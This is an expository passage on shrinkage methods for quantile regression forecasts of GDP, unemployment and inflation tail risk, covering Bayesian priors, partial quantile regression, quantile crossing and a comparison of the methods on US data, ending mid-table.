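Averaging regressions that each use one indicator works well when the indicators measure roughly the same thing, such as the tightness of credit. It fails when the outcome depends on the difference between indicators. Suppose growth risk depends on the gap between two interest rates, with true coefficients of 1 and −1, equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. A regression on the first rate alone gives it a slope of 0.1, and averaging halves that to 0.05. A forecaster who suspects that a gap matters would do better to include the gap itself as an indicator.

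Equal weights need no estimation, but they give useless indicators as much weight as useful ones. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the weights for the chosen quantile and lets them change over time. The estimated weights have sampling noise, which equal weights avoid.

### One factor for one quantile

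Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt proposed partial quantile regression in 2016. It compresses the predictors into a single series, called a factor, whose weights depend on the outcome, the quantile and the horizon. As Carriero and colleagues apply it, the method has three steps:

1. For each predictor i, run a quantile regression of the outcome on a constant and that predictor alone, and keep the slope $\hat\phi_{i,\tau}$.
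2. In each quarter, combine the predictors using those slopes as weights. In its simplest form the factor is $f_{\tau,t}=\sum_i\hat\phi_{i,\tau}x_{i,t}$.
3. Run a quantile regression of the outcome on a constant, its own lag and the factor, and forecast with the result.

The final regression has three coefficients, whether the factor summarises eight predictors or two hundred.

Apart from how the two methods treat the lagged outcome, the factor in step 2 is J times the predictor part of the averaged forecast. Averaging fixes the coefficient on this factor at 1/J, while partial quantile regression estimates it. So both methods restrict the predictors' relative weights, but only averaging restricts the overall size of those weights.

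The usual way to build a factor is principal components, which finds the weighted sum of the predictors that varies the most. The calculation doesn't use the outcome, so the factor is the same for growth and inflation, and for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Suppose a dataset contains twenty housing series and one credit spread. The first principal component will mostly track housing because most of the series are about housing. If only the spread moves the 5% quantile of growth, partial quantile regression will give the spread a large weight and the housing series small ones.

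This targeting chooses the weights using the same outcomes that the final regression is fitted to, so some of the apparent fit is noise. Principal components can't overfit the outcome in this way. Partial least squares is the least-squares version of the method. In the extreme case where the predictors have equal variances and are uncorrelated in the sample, its one-factor forecast is identical to that of an ordinary regression on all of them, with no shrinkage. The method therefore reduces noise only to the extent that the predictors move together. That assumption is reasonable here because macroeconomic series do move together.

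Targeting the factors to each quantile may also matter less than targeting them to the variable being forecast. Carriero and colleagues found that the factors for different quantiles were strongly correlated at a given horizon.

### Bayesian quantile regression

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a distribution for the coefficients before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data given the coefficients. The result is the posterior. A prior concentrated around zero shrinks the coefficients, and the narrower it is, the more it shrinks them.

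Quantile regression doesn't supply a likelihood, however. A model for the 5% quantile puts 5% of outcomes below a line but leaves open where they fall below it, a difficulty that *Bayesian empirical likelihood for quantile regression* (2012) describes as the main obstacle to Bayesian work on quantiles. Yu and Moyeed (2001), in *Bayesian quantile regression*, got around it by assuming that the errors follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, with density

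$$f(u)=\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{s}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\rho_\tau(u)}{s}\right),$$

where s is the scale parameter. Because the check loss sits in the exponent, maximising this likelihood minimises the check loss. Yu and Moyeed also proved that the posterior is a proper distribution even when the prior is completely flat.

The link to ridge follows in two lines. With independent normal priors of mean zero and variance v, the log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

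$$-\frac{1}{s}\sum_t\rho_\tau(y_{t+h}-x_t'\beta_\tau)-\frac{1}{2v}\sum_i\beta_{\tau,i}^2 .$$

Multiplying by −s gives the ridge problem with λ = s/v. The most probable coefficients under a normal prior are therefore the ridge estimates, and under a Laplace prior they are the lasso estimates. Forecasters usually use the posterior mean instead, which is almost never exactly zero under a Laplace prior, so the Bayesian lasso keeps all the predictors and only shrinks their coefficients.

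#### A mixture of normals

The asymmetric Laplace density is awkward to combine with a normal prior. Researchers solve this by writing each error as

$$\varepsilon_t=a\,z_t+b\sqrt{s\,z_t}\;u_t,\qquad a=\frac{1-2\tau}{\tau(1-\tau)},\qquad b^2=\frac{2}{\tau(1-\tau)},$$

where $u_t$ is standard normal and $z_t$ is an exponential variable with mean s. At the median, a is 0 and b² is 8. At τ = 0.05, a is about 19 and b² about 42, so a large $z_t$ pushes the error far upward and also makes it more variable.

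We don't observe $z_t$, but if we did, the model would be an ordinary regression with normal errors. The outcome minus $a z_t$ would have mean $x_t'\beta_\tau$ and variance $b^2 s z_t$, and this normal likelihood would be easy to combine with a normal prior on $\beta_\tau$.

The Gibbs sampler exploits this by drawing each unknown in turn, given the latest values of the others:

1. Draw $z_t$ for every quarter. Its reciprocal follows an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean $\sqrt{a^2+2b^2}\,/\,|y_{t+h}-x_t'\beta_\tau|$.
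2. Draw the scale s from an inverse gamma distribution.
3. Draw all the coefficients together from a normal distribution with variance $V=(X'WX+V_0^{-1})^{-1}$ and mean $VX'W(y-az)$. Here $V_0$ is the prior variance and W is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/(b^2sz_t)$.
4. If the prior has unknown parameters of its own, draw those too, and return to step 1.

Step 3 is a weighted least squares regression with a ridge-like term, $V_0^{-1}$, that shrinks the coefficients toward zero. Step 1 sets the weights. Quarters closer to the current line tend to get a smaller $z_t$ and therefore a larger weight. This weighting lets a series of least squares regressions imitate the check loss, in which a distant outlier pulls on the line no harder than a nearby observation on the same side.

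After many rounds, the draws behave like a sample from the posterior. Carriero and colleagues run 6,000 rounds for each quantile, discard the first 1,000, and forecast with the average of the remaining coefficients. Successive draws resemble each other, so the 5,000 retained draws typically give about as much information as 1,000 to 2,500 independent ones, judging by the reported inefficiency factors of 2 to 5. This is ample for estimating an average. Kohns and Szendrei point out that the sampler remains valid even when predictors outnumber observations.

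### The Minnesota prior

The Minnesota prior takes its name from forecasting work in Minneapolis and is a standard choice in macroeconomics. In the version that Carriero and colleagues use, every coefficient has a prior mean of zero, and the prior variances are:

| Coefficient | Prior variance | With the usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the outcome | λ₁ | 0.04 |
| Predictor i | λ₁λ₂σ²_y/σ²_i | 0.01 σ²_y/σ²_i |
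| Constant | 1000σ²_y | 1000σ²_y |

The usual settings are λ₁ = 0.04 and λ₂ = 0.25. The terms σ²_y and σ²_i are the variances of the outcome and the predictor, both estimated from the data available at the forecast date. Their ratio adjusts the prior for units, so the predictors do not need to be rescaled first. The prior barely shrinks the constant, so heavy shrinkage pulls the forecast toward a historical quantile rather than zero.

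A prior variance of 0.01 means a prior standard deviation of 0.1, so under the prior, a one-standard-deviation move in a predictor typically shifts the quantile by about a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation. That is modest for one predictor, but the effects add up. With 28 uncorrelated predictors, the prior standard deviation of their combined effect is 0.1 × √28, or about half the outcome's standard deviation. With 200, it is 1.4 times the outcome's standard deviation, so the quantile would vary more than growth itself. A prior variance that is small enough for 28 predictors is therefore too large for 200.

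The models in *Nonlinearities in Macroeconomic Tail Risk* (Prüser and Huber, 2023), some with over 1,000 coefficients, are much larger than those of Carriero and colleagues. Prüser and Huber give this size as their reason for also trying a version in which the data help determine λ₁ and λ₂.

Carriero and colleagues also have a version that estimates the tightness, with a single parameter δ in place of the fixed settings λ₁ and λ₂. The prior variance is δ for the lag and δσ²_y/σ²_i for the other predictors, and an added step in the sampler draws δ. The prior mean of δ is 0.04, the same as λ₁. No parameter corresponds to λ₂, so at δ = 0.04 the other predictors have four times the prior variance that they have in the fixed version. Comparing the two versions therefore measures the combined effect of estimating the tightness and dropping the extra shrinkage on the other predictors.

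### The horseshoe prior

Ridge and Minnesota priors shrink strong predictors along with weak ones. The horseshoe prior tries to separate them by giving each coefficient a prior variance of its own:

$$\beta_{\tau,j}\sim N(0,\ \nu^2\psi_j^2),\qquad \nu\sim C^+(0,1),\qquad \psi_j\sim C^+(0,1).$$

The global scale ν is common to all predictors and can shrink all their coefficients. The local scale $\psi_j$ can offset this shrinkage for an individual predictor. $C^+(0,1)$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with extremely fat tails. Half of its draws are below 1, but about 6% exceed 10 and 0.6% exceed 100. So a few predictors can have large coefficients even if ν is tiny. Prüser and Huber show that ridge and Minnesota priors have the same global and local structure, except that ridge fixes every local scale at 1 and the Minnesota prior fixes its local variances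 at σ²_y/σ²_i.

Kohns and Szendrei brought the horseshoe to Bayesian quantile regression. They show that if the predictors are roughly uncorrelated, the posterior mean of a coefficient, given the scales and the $z_t$, is

$$(1-\kappa_j)\,\hat\beta_{\tau,j},\qquad \kappa_j=\frac{1}{1+\nu^2\psi_j^2 w_j},$$

where $\hat\beta_{\tau,j}$ is the estimate without shrinkage and $w_j$ measures how much the data reveal about that coefficient. A κ of 0 means no shrinkage and a κ of 1 means complete shrinkage. When $\nu\sqrt{w_j}$ equals 1, the prior density of κ has the U shape that gives the horseshoe its name. About 41% of the probability lies within 0.1 of either end, and only 13% lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A coefficient is therefore likely to keep nearly all of its size or lose nearly all of it. The Bayesian lasso lacks this U shape.

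Adding up 1 − κ over all the predictors gives a rough count of how many the model uses. For example, if ten of 200 predictors have κ = 0.05 and the rest have κ = 0.98, the effective model size is about 13. Kohns and Szendrei warn that this is a diagnostic and doesn't identify which variables belong in the model. When predictors are highly correlated, it is easier to estimate how many belong than to tell which ones do.

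The horseshoe prior needs no tuning, which is convenient when estimating eleven quantiles at several horizons. It assumes that most of the signal comes from a few predictors, and economists disagree about whether this is true of macroeconomic data.

### Making large models feasible

#### An exact shortcut

Step 3 is the slow part of the Gibbs sampler. A standard method inverts a K × K matrix, where K is the number of predictors, so computation time grows with K³. The sampler repeats this inversion thousands of times for every quantile and forecast date.

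Kohns and Szendrei adapted an algorithm that avoids this inversion. Let D be the diagonal matrix of prior variances, let $\Phi=W^{1/2}X$ be the weighted predictors, and let $\alpha=W^{1/2}(y-az)$ be the weighted outcomes. One draw of the coefficients then takes four steps:

1. Draw a set of coefficients u from the prior N(0, D), and a set of T standard normal errors δ.
2. Compute the outcomes that these would have produced, ζ = Φu + δ.
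3. Solve (ΦDΦ′ + I)w = α − ζ for w.
4. Set β = u + DΦ′w.

The algorithm simulates a fake dataset from the prior, compares it with the real one, and corrects the coefficients for the difference. This gives an exact draw from the required distribution. Step 3 has T equations, one per quarter, regardless of the number of predictors, and the total work grows with T²K.

The saving is large only when K is much larger than T. With 160 quarters and 1,000 predictors, T²K is about 39 times smaller than K³. With 200 predictors, roughly the number in FRED-QD, it is only about 1.6 times smaller, so the choice of algorithm hardly matters. The algorithm works for any prior that is normal once its scales are known, including ridge and Minnesota priors.

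#### Variational approximation

Prüser and Huber go further and give up sampling altogether. Variational Bayes replaces the posterior p with a simpler distribution q and makes q as close to p as possible. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The posterior is unknown, but minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising

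$$E_q[\log p(\xi,y)]-E_q[\log q(\xi)],$$

where ξ stands for all the unknowns. This quantity, called the evidence lower bound, involves only the prior, the likelihood and q, all of which the researcher can write down.

To keep the problem manageable, Prüser and Huber make q a product of separate distributions for the coefficients, the scale s and the $z_t$. The calculation then resembles the Gibbs sampler without the random draws. It updates the distribution of the coefficients using the expected values of 1/s and 1/$z_t$, updates the other two distributions in the same way, and repeats these steps until the values barely change. In their timing exercise with artificial data, the computing time of a sampler with 10,000 rounds rose steeply with the number of predictors, while that of the variational method rose only slightly. They ran their whole forecasting study on an ordinary desktop computer.

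The product form ignores dependence between the blocks, which typically makes the approximate posterior too narrow. Prüser and Huber cite a warning that such approximations may do poorly in models with many hidden variables, and this model has one for every quarter. But forecasts depend only on the centre of the posterior, and the approximation produced forecasts very similar to those from sampling. It is harder to defend as a way to measure how uncertain a coefficient is.

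### Reading the posterior intervals

Even exact sampling gives unreliable intervals, because the asymmetric Laplace likelihood is a device for estimating a quantile and isn't meant to describe how the data are distributed. For the 5% quantile of growth, it implies that errors above the line average 20s and errors below it only about 1.05s, where s is the scale parameter, which gives a long right tail. For the 95% quantile, it implies a long left tail, and growth can't follow both distributions.

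*Posterior Inference in Bayesian Quantile Regression with Asymmetric Laplace Likelihood* (Yang, Wang and He, 2016) shows that a larger sample doesn't fix this, because the posterior spread still depends on s. An earlier analysis of 753 women's working hours had set s to 1, which produced very narrow intervals. Yang and colleagues recommend estimating s from the average check loss at the median, which gave 429 in these data. Interval width is roughly proportional to the square root of s, so this makes the intervals about 21 times wider.

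They propose a correction that removes the dependence on s. If $\hat\Sigma$ is the posterior variance of the coefficients and Q is again the average of $x_tx_t'$, the corrected variance is

$$\hat\Sigma_{adj}=\frac{T\,\tau(1-\tau)}{s^2}\,\hat\Sigma\,Q\,\hat\Sigma .$$

In simulations with fat-tailed errors, 200 observations and τ = 0.10, 90% intervals contained the true coefficient 83% to 85% of the time without the correction and 91% to 92% with it. The shortfall was larger when the spread of the errors depended on a predictor. At the median, uncorrected intervals for that predictor's coefficient contained the true value 77% of the time with 200 observations and 75% with 500, so more data didn't help. The correction raised coverage to about 90%.

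This doesn't fully solve the problem for macroeconomic forecasters. The simulations had two predictors and independent observations, and the theory assumes a sample large enough that the prior has little effect on the posterior. With 100 predictors and 160 quarters, the prior has a large effect, and overlapping annual growth rates are far from independent. A narrow posterior interval around a tail coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the coefficient is precisely estimated.

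The scale s also affects the forecasts, since the equivalent ridge penalty is s/v. Many samplers estimate s along with the other parameters, but Kohns and Szendrei (2025) fix it at 1 in *Joint Quantile Shrinkage*. They justify the likelihood as a rule for updating beliefs with a loss function, which doesn't require assuming Laplace errors, and they cite a finding that the scale hardly matters in large enough samples. It could matter more in a short sample. With s fixed, switching growth from percentages to decimals would change the balance between the data and the prior unless the researcher also adjusted the prior.

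### Quantile crossing

The methods so far estimate each quantile separately, so nothing keeps them in order. Suppose the fitted 5% quantile is −1 + x and the fitted 10% quantile is −0.6 + 0.7x. When x is 0, they are −1 and −0.6, which is the right order. When x is 2, they are 1.0 and 0.8, which would mean a 5% chance of growth below 1.0% and a 10% chance of growth below 0.8%. This impossible result is called quantile crossing. As Kohns and Szendrei note in *Joint Quantile Shrinkage*, it becomes more likely with more predictors and with more quantiles, because adding quantiles brings neighbouring ones closer together.

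The easiest way to fix crossing quantiles is to sort each quarter's forecasts into ascending order. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone instead fit a smooth distribution through them. Both methods give usable forecasts but don't correct the faulty coefficients. Shrinking slopes toward zero helps indirectly because flat lines can't cross, though lines shrunk by different amounts may still cross.

A more direct approach estimates all the quantiles together and limits how much the slopes may differ between neighbours. Szendrei and colleagues show that a rule against crossing is itself a form of shrinkage. After rescaling the predictors to average zero and lie between −1 and 1, they require

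$$\alpha\sum_{j}|\beta_{j,\tau_q}-\beta_{j,\tau_{q-1}}|\ \le\ \text{gap between the two constants}.$$

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary quantile regression, and setting α = 1 prevents the fitted quantiles from crossing anywhere in the range of the estimation data. In the limit as α grows, each predictor has the same slope at every quantile, so predictors can only shift the distribution up or down. α is chosen by cross-validation.

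Suppose the gap between the constants is 0.4 and two predictors have slope differences of 0.3 and −0.2. The absolute differences add up to 0.5, which is more than the gap, so the lines cross when the first predictor is at −1 and the second at 1. The rule with α = 1 would limit this total to 0.4. With 100 predictors and the same gap, the absolute differences could average at most 0.004. Ruling out crossing in a large model therefore nearly forces the slopes to be equal. The rule also no longer guarantees that the lines won't cross when predictors leave their past range, as many did in 2020.

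*Joint Quantile Shrinkage* uses a prior instead of a hard limit. The slopes at one quantile equal those at the quantile below plus a random change, and the prior shrinks the changes toward zero. A predictor's effect can still differ in the tail if the data support it. The prior makes crossing less likely but not impossible. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (Huber, Poon and Zhu, 2026) applies a related idea to 33 countries at once. Each country's coefficients vary smoothly from quantile to quantile, and the prior pulls them toward a common path designed to avoid crossing. Huber and colleagues prove that crossing becomes arbitrarily unlikely as the countries' deviations from that path shrink.

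In effect, these models pull the 5% slopes toward those of neighbouring quantiles, where the data are more plentiful, and not only toward zero.

The last column of this table follows from each method's assumptions, not from its forecasting record.

| Method | Shrinks toward | Tuning needed | Setting it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Zero, without reaching it | λ | Many correlated predictors with small effects |
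| Lasso | Zero, exactly for some predictors | λ | A few useful predictors that aren't close substitutes |
| Elastic net | Zero, exactly for some predictors | Two penalty strengths | Groups of similar predictors, some of them useless |
| Averaging one-predictor regressions | A forecast from the constant and own lag | None | Indicators that measure much the same thing |
| Partial quantile regression | One weighted sum of the predictors | Number of factors, usually one | Predictors with strong common movements |
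| Minnesota prior | Zero, with more shrinkage on other predictors than on the own lag | λ₁ and λ₂, usually 0.04 and 0.25 | Moderately large sets with many small effects |
| Horseshoe prior | Zero for weak predictors, little change for strong ones | None | A few strong predictors among many weak ones |
| Penalties across quantiles | Equal slopes at all quantiles | α, or a prior on the slope changes | Several quantiles forecast together |

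## A direct comparison of methods on US data

Carriero and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same US data. They ranked partial quantile regression first in their 2022 Cleveland Fed working paper, but favoured Bayesian quantile regression in the article they published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2025. The scores below come from the working paper and offer reasonable support for both rankings.

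### Five forecasting problems

Three of the five problems concern GDP growth and differ only in the predictors. The small model is the growth-at-risk regression of Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, with lagged growth and the NFCI. The large model replaces the NFCI with eight indicators:

- the NFCI's four subindexes, for risk, credit, leverage and nonfinancial leverage
- the yields on Baa-rated and Aaa-rated corporate bonds, each minus the ten-year Treasury yield
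- the growth of credit relative to GDP over four years
- the Chicago Fed's index of national economic activity

The very large model has 29 predictors, including lagged growth. Most come from a forecasting model that Bok and coauthors described in 2018, and they include retail sales, housing permits and surveys of manufacturers. Carriero and colleagues added the NFCI and the Baa spread, and chose the other predictors to have little overlap with those in their other models.

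The fourth problem is forecasting the change in the unemployment rate. The predictors are the current unemployment rate, the Baa spread, the gap between the ten-year Treasury yield and the Fed's policy rate, credit growth and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. The fifth is forecasting the change in core inflation. Its predictors are the gap between inflation and long-run inflation expectations, unemployment relative to an official estimate of its normal rate, relative import prices and credit growth.

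For each problem, Carriero and colleagues forecast 11 quantiles (0.05, 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.10, and 0.95) at horizons of 1, 4 and 12 quarters. At the two longer horizons, the growth forecasts cover the four quarters that end on the target date, so a 12-quarter forecast covers growth in the third year only.

The forecasts start in 1985 and the main results stop in 2019. That gives 140 quarters at the shortest horizon, and the outcome should fall below a well-calibrated 5% quantile forecast in about seven of them. The estimation samples start in 1971 for GDP, because the NFCI starts then, and in 1963 for the other two variables. The very large GDP model therefore has to estimate 30 coefficients from only about 55 quarters of data for its first forecast.

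### GDP growth

In this table, every score is relative to the small model estimated without shrinkage. Averaging and partial quantile regression have no entries for the small model because it has only one indicator to average or compress. The Minnesota column shows the version with fixed settings.

| GDP model | Horizon | τ | Ridge | Averaging | Partial quantile regression | Minnesota | Horseshoe |
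|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.05 | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small | 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | – | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Small | 4 | 0.05 | 1.11 | – | – | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Small | 4 | 0.95 | 1.08 | – | – | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Large | 1 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Large | 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Large | 4 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
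| Large | 4 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Very large | 4 | 0.05 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Very large | 4 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With 29 predictors, the Minnesota prior lowers the one-quarter-ahead loss by 29% at the 95% quantile, which is significant at the 1% level, and by 9% at the 5% quantile, which is not significant. Its best GDP result is therefore for unusually strong quarters, which matter least for assessing growth at risk.

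Partial quantile regression has the opposite pattern. Its loss at the 5% quantile is 26% lower than the benchmark's one quarter ahead and 30% lower a year ahead, while at the 95% quantile it gains 8% and then loses 7%. (The working paper's text places the 26% gain in the right tail, but its table has it in the left.)

Ridge is worse than the benchmark at the 5% quantile for all three GDP models and both horizons. This may be because its penalty, unlike the Minnesota prior's settings, depends on past scores, which are noisy at the 5% quantile.

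The full results give 32 relative scores for each quantile, from 16 combinations of method and GDP model at two horizons. At the median, 30 of the 32 scores are below 1, and at the 95% quantile, 25 are. At the 5% quantile, only 16 are below 1, and two of those are significant at the 10% level, both for partial quantile regression with 29 predictors. If no method were truly better than the benchmark, about three of 32 tests would reach that level by chance.

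This is weaker evidence than it looks against the argument that shrinkage should help most in the tails. The benchmark always has three coefficients, so the scores for larger models combine the effects of extra predictors and shrinkage. Suppose that 28 extra indicators would lower the loss by 10% if their true coefficients were known, and that estimation noise without shrinkage then raises it by 42%. Ignoring noise in the benchmark itself, the unpenalised regression would score 0.90 × 1.42, or 1.28. A shrinkage method that removed half the noise would score 0.90 × 1.21, or 1.09, which is 15% lower but still above 1.

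The benchmark shows whether a forecaster who now uses the small model should switch, but not how much of the gain came from shrinkage. Unpenalised regressions on the two larger sets would have shown this, but the tables don't include them.

Some comparisons within the table avoid this problem. Under the Minnesota prior, going from the small model to 29 predictors lowers the one-quarter-ahead loss by 9% at the 5% quantile and 26% at the 95% quantile. These gains come from information that shrinkage makes usable. The year-ahead comparison isolates the effect of adding predictors less well, because the small model uses the latest quarter's growth as its lag, while the bigger models use growth over the past four quarters.

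The choice of method matters even when the predictors are held fixed. In forecasts of the 5% quantile one year ahead, using the same data with 29 predictors, ridge has a loss about 60% higher than partial quantile regression.

Only the small model completely separates the effect of shrinkage from the effect of information, and in that model shrinkage helps in the middle of the distribution. At the median, ridge scores 0.92 at both horizons, and the Minnesota prior scores 0.93 one quarter ahead and 0.91 a year ahead. In the tails, shrinkage makes little difference one quarter ahead and mostly worsens the forecasts a year ahead.

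Shrinking the large coefficient on financial conditions may cause the harm in the lower tail. The horseshoe, which tends to shrink such coefficients less, scores 0.99 a year ahead, compared with 1.11 for ridge and 1.10 for the Minnesota prior. It also gains less at the median, with scores of 0.98 and 0.96.

### Unemployment and inflation

For unemployment and inflation, the benchmark is an unpenalised regression on the same predictors as every other method, so these scores measure shrinkage alone.

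| Variable | Horizon | τ | Ridge | Averaging | Partial quantile regression | Minnesota | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment | 4 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment | 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
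| Unemployment | 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.05 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

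As expected from the noise argument, the Minnesota prior's gain here is larger in the tail than at the median in seven of the eight comparisons, although in one of those seven the difference is only one percentage point. The exception is the 5% quantile of inflation a year ahead.

The sizes are harder to explain. The unemployment model has six coefficients, including the constant. With 160 quarters and normal errors, the large-sample formula implies that estimation noise raises the loss at the 95% quantile by about 8%, so a method that removed all of it would score about 0.92. Year-ahead changes overlap, which leaves less independent evidence. If four quarters counted as only one, noise would add about 34%, and removing it all would give a score of 0.75. The Minnesota prior scores exactly that, but partial quantile regression scores 0.52. (The text of the working paper mentions gains of up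 to 40% here, and the table has 48%.)

The same calculation for inflation at the median, with five coefficients and the same generous allowance for overlap, gives a score of 0.91, but ridge scores 0.69. Either the formula badly understates the noise or these methods also correct something other than noise.

A likely explanation is that the relationships between the predictors and inflation changed. The inflation model is estimated on data from 1963 onward, including the 1970s, and tested on the much quieter decades after 1985. If the predictors mattered less in the later period, smaller coefficients would have produced better forecasts. Results from the version of the Minnesota prior whose tightness is estimated from the data are consistent with this explanation. For most quantiles of inflation, the estimated prior variance fell over time, which means that shrinkage increased.

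Carriero and colleagues also tested each predictor separately by adding it to a regression on the lag alone. For unemployment a year ahead, hardly any predictors improved the tail forecasts, although most had coefficients that looked clearly different from zero in the full sample. For inflation, import prices and the gap from expected inflation helped in the left tail one quarter ahead, but nothing helped consistently in the right tail. Useful predictors were easier to find for GDP growth, where the index of national activity and some of the NFCI's components were relatively strong predictors.

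Shrinkage may help forecast unemployment and inflation partly by limiting the damage from predictors that don't help. A regression on the lag alone, or a plain historical quantile, would have made a good second benchmark. The tables include no such benchmark, so a score of 0.75 means only that the Minnesota prior beats an unpenalised regression with five predictors, which may itself do worse than a model with fewer.

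Scores for year-ahead forecasts of the lower tail of inflation differ widely between neighbouring quantiles. Ridge's score falls from 1.18 at the 5% quantile to 0.88 at the 10% quantile, and that of partial quantile regression falls from 1.42 to 1.07. Simple averaging does best at both quantiles, with 0.86 and 0.71, but none of these scores is significantly below 1. Such large differences suggest that a few quarters determine the results.

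A smaller gain can also be significant when a larger one isn't. At the 95% quantile of unemployment a year ahead, the Minnesota prior's score of 0.75 isn't significant, but the 0.90 from the version with estimated tightness is, at the 5% level. The smaller gain was presumably spread more evenly across quarters. The tests are one-sided, so they can't show that a method is significantly worse than the benchmark, and the missing significance mark next to 1.42 doesn't indicate how reliable that failure is.

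#### Fixed or estimated tightness

Fixing the tightness of the Minnesota prior in advance worked better than estimating it from the data. Across both variables, both horizons and all 11 quantiles, the fixed version had the lower loss in 43 of 44 cases and tied in the other.

Too little shrinkage is probably a large part of the problem, because the estimated version lacks the extra shrinkage on predictors other than the lag. When Carriero and colleagues tried different fixed settings, a tighter prior than their baseline usually improved the unemployment and inflation forecasts further, but it made the small GDP model's forecasts worse. No setting was best in every case, and they kept the conventional one.

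#### Longer horizons

Carriero and colleagues report that gains from shrinkage generally grow with the horizon, except in the small GDP model. Between one and four quarters, their results show this pattern for unemployment and inflation but mostly not for GDP. With the Minnesota prior, the continuous ranked probability score for GDP, weighted toward the left tail, rises from 0.90 to 0.98 of the benchmark's in both of the larger models, so most of the gain disappears.

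### Forecasts that jump around

Partial quantile regression has both the best score in the study, 0.52, and the worst, 1.42. Its tail forecasts can also be very volatile at long horizons, for inflation and especially for unemployment. Because of this volatility, Carriero and colleagues wondered whether its good scores were partly illusory.

The quantile score does not depend on the order of the quarters, so shuffling them while keeping each forecast with its outcome leaves the score unchanged. But the order matters to a central bank, which would have to explain why the 95% quantile forecast for unemployment jumped by two percentage points in spring and fell back in summer.

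False alarms also add little to the check loss. Suppose a steady forecast puts the 95% quantile of next year's change in unemployment at 1 point, and a jumpy one puts it at 3 points in some quarters. If unemployment then rises by 4 points, the steady forecast has a loss of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and the jumpy one has a loss of 0.95. The difference of 1.90 offsets the extra loss from nineteen quarters in which the jumpy forecast was two points too high for no reason. This is how the score should work, because exceeding a 95% quantile is meant to carry a heavy penalty. But a method can earn an excellent score by jumping often and being right once, in a deep recession.

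However, Carriero and colleagues' plots of average scores over time, which cover the 10% and 90% quantiles, show partial quantile regression ahead of the other methods for unemployment throughout the sample, well before 2008. At the 90% quantile, its year-ahead loss is 33% below the benchmark's, so lucky forecasts in one recession can't fully explain its advantage there.

The methods differ more at 12 quarters. The advantage of partial quantile regression grows for unemployment and for the two larger GDP models. In those GDP models, the lower-tail forecasts from ridge and the Minnesota prior hardly respond to the business cycle, while those from partial quantile regression move more. It isn't obvious which is preferable, because growth three years ahead is very hard to predict and a nearly flat forecast could be appropriate.

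### Recessions, the pandemic and hindsight

Carriero and colleagues repeated the exercise with rolling estimation windows, leaving out the 29-predictor model because the windows were too short for it. The main findings held with few exceptions. The ranking of the leading methods was also mostly stable as they extended the evaluation period, including through 2020 and 2021.

The size of the gains was less stable. Relative scores for GDP growth and unemployment typically rose around the 2007–09 recession, meaning shrinkage lost some of its advantage over the benchmark as the tail events occurred. The change was smaller for inflation. During the pandemic, scores rose in some cases and fell in others, usually by less than around the 2007–09 recession.

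An economic collapse that no method predicts tends to push relative scores toward 1. In the second quarter of 2020, US GDP fell at an annual rate of about 30%. If one method had forecast a 10% quantile of −1% and another −3%, their losses would have been 26.1 and 24.3, a ratio of 0.93. In an ordinary recession quarter with growth of −5%, the same two forecasts would have had losses of 3.6 and 1.8, a ratio of 0.50. A few quarters like spring 2020 can therefore hide real differences between methods, which is a good reason to exclude them from the main tables.

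The GDP forecasts may also benefit from hindsight in the data. *Machine-learning Growth at Risk* (Adrian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the NFCI is built with smoothing techniques that may let later data influence earlier values. All three GDP models, including the benchmark, use the NFCI or its components, so it is unclear which models any bias in the relative scores would favour. It could favour the small model, whose only indicator is the NFCI. The unemployment model doesn't use the index.

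### How the ranking changed

The working paper called partial quantile regression the best-performing method, based on the size of its gains and their consistency across problems, horizons and quantiles. The unemployment and inflation scores show that the choice was close. The next table covers all 44 scores for each method (two variables, two horizons and 11 quantiles). The averages are simple means of the relative scores.

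| Method | Average score | Best | Worst | Scores below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.18 | 40 of 44 |
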